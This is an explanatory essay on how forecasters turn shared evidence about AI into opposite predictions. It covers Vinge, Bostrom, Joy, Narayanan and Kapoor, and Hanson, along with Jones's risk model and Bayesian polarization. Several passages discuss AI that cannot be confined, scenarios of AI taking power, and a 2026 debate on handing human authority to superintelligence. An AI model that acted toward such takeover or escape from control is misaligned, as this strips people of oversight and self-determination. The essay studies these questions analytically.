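# How Forecasters Read the Same Evidence About Advanced Technology as Catastrophic or Transformative

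## The two forecasts and the terms they use

People who study the future of advanced technology, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), disagree unusually widely about where it leads. Some expect an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Others expect a post-human transformation, in which technology turns humanity into beings or a civilization with abilities far beyond those of present humans. A third group expects neither, at least over any period one can usefully forecast. All three groups use much the same public evidence about the growth of computing power, the history of earlier inventions and, more recently, the performance of AI systems.

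All three forecasts appear in one early essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He also argued that a mind better than a human one would be better at developing technology, including still better minds, so each round would take less time than the last. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought the step from human to greater-than-human intelligence would be as large as the step from animals to humans.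 He called it the Singularity, and what followed it the Post-Human era.

Vinge wrote that this era could be "pretty bad", and gave the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He also described a golden age in which humans become their own successors, live as long as the universe allows, and treat kindly those who prefer to stay as they are. He accepted, too, that the Singularity might never happen. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than their colleagues assumed. If they were right, a brain might have been ten billion times as powerful as the computers of 1992. Vinge reasoned that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that would never "wake up".

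The hardware curve was evidence about whether superhuman intelligence would arrive, but Vinge's view of whether its arrival would be good depended almost entirely on other beliefs, chiefly about control. He argued that nobody could safely confine a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers, and that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would also make it weaker than its unrestricted competitors. According to Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler also expected superhuman intelligence soon but thought that people could confine it and use its results safely.

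### Four families of futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sorted the long-run possibilities into four families. In extinction, humans die out and leave no meaningful successor. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In a plateau, technology levels off at or somewhat above its present level and human life stays recognizably the same. Bostrom gave the last family, posthumanity, a deliberately rough threshold. Any one of several changes would meet it, including a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with cognitive capacities well beyond the present human maximum. A civilization could therefore qualify through a sufficiently radical change in living conditions, without any change to human nature.

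Existential catastrophe does not correspond exactly to any of the four. Bostrom's term is existential disaster, which covers the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic curtailment of its potential for desirable development. A disaster is existential only if humanity cannot recover from it. Bostrom thought an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would probably leave people who could rebuild, and that a pandemic that killed 95 percent of the world's population might too, so he did not count either immense disaster as existential. A collapse that made advanced civilization permanently impossible would be existential even if people survived it, though he found it hard to think of a plausible example. A permanent plateau could arguably qualify as well, for example if a surveillance state kept humanity from a much better future.

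The terms also overlap because a species can disappear either by dying out or by changing so much that it no longer counts as the same species. Some forecasters hope for the second outcome, while others count it as a loss, and the word "desirable" in Bostrom's definition does not settle who is right.

Bostrom considered the two middle families unstable over long periods. Suppose that each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 5 percent chance of ending in either extinction or a breakthrough to posthumanity. The chance that the pattern survives 100 cycles is then 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. The pattern could continue indefinitely only if the chance of breaking out shrank toward zero quickly enough. A plateau might last longer, since a stable political system could maintain it, but it too becomes less likely as the period lengthens. The cumulative probabilities of extinction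 and of reaching a posthuman condition at some point can only rise with time.

This argument has no date in it, so it would be consistent with many more centuries of ordinary human life. Those who forecast catastrophe and those who forecast transformation in the coming decades both need a further premise, that technology will soon change the human condition radically. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes how much depends on this premise. He criticizes the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Its advocates expect that humanity may live on as digital copies if all goes well, and that machines could make humanity extinct or irrelevant if all goes badly. Thorstad rejects the assumption that AI will improve this quickly, and anyone who agrees with him loses the main reason to expect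 either outcome.

### Kurzweil's optimism and Joy's reply

An exchange around 2000 between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy is perhaps the clearest case of two people agreeing about the technology but disagreeing about its consequences. Kurzweil argued in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that technical progress would accelerate and that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls reading part of the book before publication and feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

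Joy mostly accepted the technical forecast, though he was qualified to dispute it. He was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped design several microprocessors. He had once believed that physical limits might begin to slow the improvement of chips around 2010, but advances in molecular electronics changed his mind. He now expected that by 2030 manufacturers would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he considered enough for what Kurzweil envisioned.

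Joy also feared self-replication, because a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that can copy itself may become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He worried that small groups might be able to build the new technologies with little beyond knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities. After decades of struggling to make software reliable, he thought that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He also wrote that a person downloaded into a machine would probably not be human in any sense we understand, and that near immortality might not be the best utopia to pursue. He therefore urged relinquishment, a decision to stop developing the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' abandonment of biological weapons as a precedent.

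Joy's essay cites an optimist and a pessimist whose estimates are compatible. It quotes Kurzweil, the optimist, as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". The philosopher John Leslie estimates that the risk of extinction is at least 30 percent (over the next five centuries, according to Bostrom). Someone who put the risk at exactly 30 percent would also give humanity a better than even chance. Joy found neither estimate encouraging. His friend Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, was calmer and told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

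### The normal-technology reading

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor deny the premise that Kurzweil and Joy shared. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) forecasts that even powerful AI will spread gradually and change society as electricity or the internet did. "Normal" is a slightly misleading word, since electricity changed almost everything. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised this objection with Narayanan in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, saying that something on that scale still feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan replied that AI deserves to be taken seriously, but that its effects will arrive over decades, not months or years.

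The argument is that an invention takes time to affect the world. A developer first has to turn a capable model into a useful product. Users then have to learn what the product is good for, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Because AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, they see many points at which people can intervene. They also think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent.

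Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, which makes it harder to score than Vinge's dated prediction. They also say they do not know what will happen once AI is far more advanced than it is today, and they do not claim that progress will stop there. Their view is therefore consistent with Bostrom's long-run argument and conflicts mainly with the word "soon".

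In 2025 the two authors wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, and said one might come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This seems to concede more than the 2025 argument did, although he still held that no single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

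### Probabilities, odds and base rates

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage. For dice, it can describe how often a result comes up in many throws. Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasters use probability to express how strongly they believe it will happen. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent probability is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of five.

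Odds express the same belief as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 50 percent to odds of 1 to 1, or "even". Kurzweil's "better than even" therefore means any probability above 50 percent, which on its own allows for a risk of almost one in two. Odds also reduce Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, to one multiplication.

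A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Bostrom cites an estimate that 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct. This base rate is not very helpful for forecasting the next hundred years, because it gives no time scale and because no other species had vaccines or nuclear weapons. Statisticians call the cases a forecaster treats as comparable the reference class, and the choice of class can decide the forecast. Vinge compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the rise of humans among the animals, a single case in which the change was abrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and earlier industrial technologies, which took decades to spread.

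Researchers often put questions of this kind to superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Participants assign probabilities to future events, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Most of the tournament questions were short-range, so a good record is better evidence of skill at predicting next year than at predicting 2100.

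### Where readers of the same evidence part

Forecasters disagree about the same facts partly because they start with different priors, the probabilities they assign to an outcome before considering the evidence. Thorstad considers sustained, very rapid growth in machine intelligence so implausible at the outset that only strong evidence could make it credible. Someone with Vinge's prior would need much less evidence to be persuaded.

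Forecasters can also differ about what the same evidence shows. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he had worked on with the company's Claude model. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, was implicitly reacting to this news when he wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Wang expected that AI could soon contribute more to progress than anyone else in nearly every field, and warned in the same post that humanity might lose control of it. On the normal-technology reading, such an announcement changes little. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a year earlier that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance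 quickly. Their position is consistent, but evidence against it has to come from something other than a laboratory result, such as how fast businesses and institutions change.

Finally, forecasters may expect the same event and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate Liron Shapira published in November 2026, the podcast host Prakash Narayanan gave a 5 percent chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by 2050, but put the probability of doom by that year at zero.

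## When catastrophe and transformation name the same event

Prakash Narayanan's two numbers fit together only if someone can lose a human body and still count as a living human. He evidently thinks so. In the transcript that Shapira published, he allows that all biological creatures might die but rules out the death of all humans. Anyone who believes that people end when their bodies do would have to count his 5 percent as doom. His probability of doom would then rise from zero to at least 5 percent, although he would expect exactly the same events. (He was less firm early in the conversation, when he put doom at probably zero and perhaps 5 percent at the high end.)

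He and Shapira disagree partly about what will happen. He thinks no single AI can take control of the world, because many parties are competing and somebody has to pay for every data center. They also disagree about labels and values. Suppose that by 2150 no biological humans remain, but a civilization of their digital or artificial successors is flourishing. Two forecasters could give this outcome the same probability, but one would report it as an existential catastrophe and the other as a post-human transformation.

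### Moravec and Hanson on descendants

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a "postbiological" future in which humanity's own artificial progeny have usurped it, and he insisted that this was not oblivion. Charles Platt reported in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 magazine profile, that Moravec expected robots as smart as people by 2040. The machines would then evolve on their own and make humans extinct in their present form, which Moravec considered the best thing people could hope for.

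Moravec's 1993 essay *The Age of Robots* describes a future in which machines support humans rather than kill them. Robot companies do all the work and pay taxes that fund a long and comfortable retirement for biological humans. People may turn themselves into powerful machines, but they must then give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. Moravec's approval also depended in large part on the machines inheriting human values, and The Futurist (1999) quotes him as saying that they would "share our goals and values". Yet he also expected competition to drive their evolution in space, and it is not obvious why competition would preserve those values.

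The economist Robin Hanson makes a more explicit argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He argues that natural selection favors wariness toward rivals who exist alongside you and indulgence toward descendants, even strange ones. For at least ten thousand years, humans have inherited most of what shapes their behavior through culture, not DNA. Developers are now giving AIs that culture, including friendship, law, music and laughter, and the AIs will tend to pass it on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that future AIs are literally our descendants, and that people who fear them as they would fear invading aliens are making an evolutionary mistake.

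In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* Hanson defends this use of the word as standard in the general theory of selection. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another pebble in the same direction, the second motion is technically a descendant, and so is a novel that leads other people to write similar novels. Because the definition is so broad, Hanson has to say which descendants deserve indulgence. He chooses those that inherit the most from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants and are most likely to spread. AIs that killed off biological humans would do badly on the harm criterion.

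One objection in the replies was that evolutionary biologists use "descendants" to mean biological offspring. Another was that even if the wider sense is legitimate, Hanson has given nobody a reason to care about descendants of this kind. The second looks more serious, because a theory of selection can explain why parents love their children without establishing whom they ought to love.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, got Hanson to rate possible futures from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best) and published the ratings in Econlib (2016). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to one that reaches the age of "ems", which are computer emulations of human brains, and 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year after the ems arrived. By these ratings, the loss of every biological human would cancel only one thirtieth of the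 gain from reaching the age of ems. Caplan answered that such an extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson protested that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole is valuable enough.

Caplan also wrote that he was not even slightly worried about robots wiping out mankind, so his quarrel with Hanson did not depend on how likely that was. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was harsher about Moravec. He called *Mind Children*, the book in which Moravec developed these ideas, as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The attitude Weizenbaum attacked is still current in the industry. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on being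 the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

### What the definitions do with the case

The successors are intelligent and originated on Earth, so the disappearance of biological humans is not an annihilation in Bostrom's sense. It could still be an existential disaster under the other half of his definition, the lasting loss of desirable potential, depending on what "flourishing" means. If the successors have no conscious experience, their civilization may be busy and inventive without being good for anyone. Moravec mostly sidestepped this problem by asking how anyone could prove that a machine was not conscious if it seemed conscious and claimed to be. That is a fair question, but it leaves open the possibility that the successors are not conscious.

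Even a clear moral verdict might not settle whether an event counts as a catastrophe. The mathematician Olle Häggström discusses an extreme case in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Suppose, as Bostrom once did, that pleasure is the only thing of value and that this is an objective truth. A superintelligence that acted on it would rearrange all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so everyone would die. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had written that if morality called for human extinction, it would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". Häggström partly agrees, but a person could accept that extinction was best from an impartial point of view and still regret it as a human. He thinks Bostrom came very close to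 that position.

Researchers who want to estimate the probability of catastrophe need a definition that someone could check. The Forecasting Research Institute chose one for a study that brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger. It defined existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that for at least a million years kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the human population below one million. The institute had wanted a definition closer to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential but could not find satisfactory criteria.

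One commenter on the study said this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI taking power. In the scenarios he found most likely, the economy grows enormously and the AIs or people in power keep some humans around. If he put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at 40 percent, he would have to answer the institute's question with about 10 percent.

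In the successor case, no biological humans remain, so the population is below one million and the outcome is a catastrophe under the institute's wording unless digital people count as human. The commenter counted them, provided that humanity had chosen them as its successors. His definition of catastrophe is therefore wider than the institute's for takeovers that leave people alive, but narrower for transitions that people wanted.

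Other surveys ask directly for a value judgment. Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 and later posted the results as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, once machines of roughly human ability existed. The median respondent gave a 75 percent chance that it would happen within 30 years. They also asked how positive or negative the long-run impact on humanity would be, and respondents divided 100 percent among the options. Moravec and Caplan could agree on timing and, if both were certain of the successor case, put all their probability at opposite ends of the impact scale. Averaging the impact answers mixes what experts expect with what they want, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

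### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how people who agree on the odds and the labels may still disagree about what to do.

The paper weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. Suppose that advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g of 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carries a probability δ of 1 percent of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then stop. Another year brings growth of g and costs δ times v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. Society should therefore stop when

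v = g/δ.

Here g/δ is 10. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to further consumption, so society should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings the accumulated risk of extinction to about one in three. Jones also tries a more sharply curved function, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, which puts a ceiling on well-being. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent accumulated risk of extinction.

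If δ is 2 percent, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the paper is no guide to the actual danger, but it does show how much the successor case could matter. Jones gives extinction a value of zero. Someone with Hanson's values might think that half of all extinctions would leave successors about as well off as the human survivors would have been. That person would use a δ of 1 percent instead of Caplan's 2 percent and, under logarithmic utility, would recommend 40 years of AI instead of none.

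In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent in return for 10 percent annual growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because the benefits of consumption have a ceiling. If the AI also halves the death rate, however, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent. Jones says that longer lives and the risk of extinction are in the same units, so the ceiling does not matter.

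Jones himself raises the main objection to his model, which is that it treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each individual faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### When to build superintelligence

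Waiting is the main subject of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

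(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would put it at one third.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow, the best delay is usually no more than a few years. The longest delays make sense when progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves too little if it is very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the actual system. The best date also varies from person to person, since someone old or gravely ill has more reason to hurry than someone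 young and healthy, even if they agree about the risk.

Bostrom has said that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable. His later models account for how few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and this tends to lengthen the delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

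The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this, noting that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay reduces existential risk. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it prolongs humanity's exposure to them. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it if the danger from AI is comparatively small.

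People who agree that launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone can still disagree about whether to launch it. Jones's model with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 implies that they should refuse if the only benefit is faster growth, but accept if the death rate also halves. Bostrom's simplest model implies that they should accept without much hesitation. Those who care about future generations as much as their own may want to wait for decades. A more accurate forecast would make them agree only if it fell on the same side of everyone's threshold for accepting the risk.

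### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A disagreement of this kind became public in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and they apply similar reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention.

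Executives at rival companies objected to the goal, though they too expected very powerful AI. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency would be "a terrible sales pitch". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but only some of them thought it would be good.

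Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern people and letting it carry out particular tasks. The two are not always easy to tell apart. In February Amodei had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and running a hospital or a power grid involves many decisions about whose interests come first.

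Amodei unequivocally rejected rule by AI, comparing it to autocracy in the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. Autocracy's advocates have claimed for millennia that it produces better decisions than democracy, and Amodei wrote that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Proof that an AI could govern better than any elected official would therefore not change his mind, but it might convince someone who reasons from the safety record of self-driving cars.

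## How one fact can support opposite forecasts

Forecasters who want the same future can still draw opposite conclusions from the same news, and neither need have made a mistake. Bayes' rule shows how. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The posterior odds are the odds a forecaster should give a claim against a rival claim after the news. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the news if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however dramatic the news.

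Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, roughly the figures that skeptical and worried participants gave the Forecasting Research Institute. Both then learn a fact that they agree is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The skeptic's odds rise from about 1:832 to about 1:166, a probability of 0.6 percent. The worried forecaster's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56 percent.

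The gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55, although both multiplied their odds by the same number. Someone who looked only at the percentages might think the skeptic had ignored the evidence. More evidence of the same strength would at first widen the gap. After three independent pieces in total, they would be at 13 and 97 percent, and only after five would the skeptic reach 79 percent, with the other forecaster close to 100. Shared evidence eventually brings the two together, but only if there is a lot of it and they agree each time about what it means.

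### Speed and direction

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both think there is a 60 percent chance that progress in AI will stall. Of the remaining 40 percent, A gives 30 percent to catastrophe and 10 percent to a good transformation, while B gives 4 percent to catastrophe and 36 percent to a good transformation. They then see a period of rapid progress, which both think had a 10 percent chance of happening if a stall is coming and a 50 percent chance under either of the other outcomes.

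To update, each forecaster multiplies the prior for each outcome by the probability of the evidence under that outcome, then divides each product by the sum of the products. For A, the product for catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The products for all three outcomes sum to 0.26, so A's new probability of catastrophe is 0.15/0.26, or 58 percent.

| Outcome | A before | A after | B before | B after |
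|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 60% | 23% | 60% | 23% |
| Catastrophe | 30% | 58% | 4% | 8% |
| Good transformation | 10% | 19% | 36% | 69% |

A now expects a catastrophe and B expects a good transformation, and both can truthfully cite the same news as the reason. But the news is not evidence about which of the two is more likely. A still considers catastrophe three times as probable as a good transformation, and B still considers it one ninth as probable. The news only made a stall less likely, and each forecaster divided the probability taken from the stall between the other two outcomes in the same ratio as before. B's probability of catastrophe has nearly doubled too, which an optimist pleased by news of fast progress could easily overlook.

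Evidence about the speed of change therefore need not bear on its direction. Kurzweil and Joy, for example, accepted much the same forecast about computer chips but disagreed about where it would lead. Speed can bear on direction if a forecaster has a theory connecting the two. Someone who thinks that rapid progress leaves too little time for safety research might consider such progress twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if a good transformation is. That would raise A's odds of catastrophe against a good transformation from 3:1 to 6:1. The theory needs its own support, which a chart of computing power cannot provide. Evidence bears on direction only if it is more probable under one of the two radical outcomes than under the other, as an AI's good behavior in tests might be.

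### When people should move in opposite directions

A and B agreed about what the news meant. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) consider people who disagree about what the evidence means. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. They agree about the board and about what good chess looks like, but the likelihood ratio for Smith being the better player is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

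Two people may also agree about how the factors in a situation are connected and how probable the evidence would be in every circumstance, and differ only in their priors. Jern and colleagues prove that such people must shift their beliefs in the same direction if background factors affect the evidence only through the hypothesis. If a background factor affects the evidence by a separate route, their beliefs may shift in opposite directions. For example, two doctors may know that a high cholesterol reading is most probable in a patient who has either Disease 1 with low blood sugar or Disease 2 with high blood sugar. If they disagree about the patient's blood sugar, the same reading can make each of them surer of a different disease.

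When the three researchers assigned random probabilities to networks of this kind, the beliefs of two simulated people moved further apart in roughly 5 to 12 percent of trials, so this divergence does not require carefully chosen numbers.

An experiment on nuclear power is closer to the disputes about AI. In 1991 the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had ended safely. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it was not. Perhaps supporters thought that breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them, while opponents thought that a safe plant does not break down. Jern and colleagues claim only that Plous's results cannot rule out this reasoning.

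### The background beliefs in the AI debate

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) try to identify the beliefs that lead people to opposite forecasts about AI from the same evidence. They divide people in these arguments into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who do not. They point out that the question of whether a transformation is coming precedes the question of whether it will be good or bad, although the second gets more attention. In the example of A and B, the first question is how likely the stall is. Fisher and Severini find three background questions that divide the camps, and they think science cannot settle any of them.

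One question is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether people could tell. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that it cannot. This belief may matter less than Fisher and Severini suggest. A follower of Searle can deny that Claude understood anything about the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis has still been proved, and a machine without understanding could transform an economy or kill people.

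Forecasters also disagree about how long a period to look at. Kurzweil plots a trend that begins just after the Big Bang, so a new AI model is the latest point in a very long series. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's effects, and his estimate was low. Slow adoption can hide almost any long-run trend in a ten-year forecast, while a delay of a few decades would be invisible on a plot that covers billions of years.

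Every technological advance makes some later advances easier, but it also creates bottlenecks, as when progress in one industry has to wait for another. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and something like Vinge's Singularity follows if innovations multiply faster. Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree about which will happen, even though Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* relies heavily on data that Modis supplied. Modis thinks the growth curves in this data are S-shaped and will level off. An S-curve looks like an exponential curve in its early stages, so the data so far are about equally probable on either view. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and each man keeps his prior. Modis's curves have sometimes failed. He expected internet use to level off at around 72 percent, but it is now about 92 percent in the United States.

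Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need favorable answers to all three questions. That is a fair criticism of those who call the outcome inevitable, but someone who gives it a 40 percent chance has much less to prove. A confident skeptic also has to take a position on the last two questions. The paper supports the skeptical side by estimating that research productivity halves about every 13 years, but the estimate comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

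Their criticism of expert surveys is more damaging. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom based his expectations about timing on polls of researchers. In the poll he conducted with Müller, about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences the two had run, and fewer than a third of those asked replied. Many respondents had probably already absorbed ideas about the Singularity. A reader who shares those ideas and treats the poll as independent confirmation would be counting the same belief twice.

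### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

A well-known result in statistics implies that two people who see enough of the same evidence will eventually agree, provided that neither has ruled out the truth and both know how the evidence relates to it. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a tiny doubt about how to interpret the evidence can make people disagree permanently.

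Here is a version of their example with round numbers. Two people watch a long series of signals, each either "a" or "b", to learn whether the world is in state A or state B. The first person begins with a probability of one third for A and the second with two thirds. The first is almost sure that the signals match the true state about 70 percent of the time, and the second is almost sure that the figure is about 72 percent. Both allow a small chance that the signals mean nothing.

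After an enormous number of signals, 70 percent have been "a". The first person is now practically certain of state A. The second expected 72 percent or 28 percent, and over so many signals a miss of two points cannot be luck. The second person therefore decides that the signals are meaningless and returns to the original estimate of two thirds. With these priors, their probabilities will end up at least a third apart whatever the signals are. Both people expected this from the start, because each was confident of learning the truth and that the other would not.

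The result does not hold for every kind of doubt. Under one natural set of assumptions, lasting disagreement requires people to take large surprises fairly seriously rather than treat them as vanishingly rare. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that the two people may come very close to agreement for long periods before they drift apart again, so a temporary consensus is weak evidence of how the argument will end.

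They defend the assumption of doubt with the example of a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons program. If inspectors found radioactive residue at one site, they would have strong evidence, and if they found it at three, they would think they had proof. If they found it everywhere, they would start to suspect their instruments. A skeptic about AI who sees new models pass one test after another may likewise begin to doubt the tests, and this is not obviously unreasonable.

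Those results concern unlimited evidence, but forecasters of events that have never happened have only limited samples. With a limited sample, people can move apart even when they know exactly how to read the evidence. According to *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026), shared evidence should on average bring Bayesians closer, but a confident person's views change so slowly in a limited sample that the distance between two people often grows.

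Trust also affects how people interpret the same evidence. The simulated agents in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) all see one another's evidence, and they always reach a consensus if they treat all of it alike. They can polarize if they discount evidence from agents whose beliefs differ from their own on several subjects. Something similar seems to happen with warnings from AI companies. A person who trusts the executives will count such a warning as evidence of danger. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects some executives of wanting regulation that shuts out competitors, so he would give the same warning very little weight.

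### Evidence that could mean either thing

The examples so far assume that people reason perfectly. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models people who make a small, common mistake. Some of the evidence they see points to A, some to B, and some could mean either. An ideal reasoner would remember the ambiguous items as ambiguous and ignore them. The people in the model immediately interpret each ambiguous item based on what they already believe, and remember only the interpretation. Their existing belief then counts twice, first when they interpret the item and again when they update on the interpretation.

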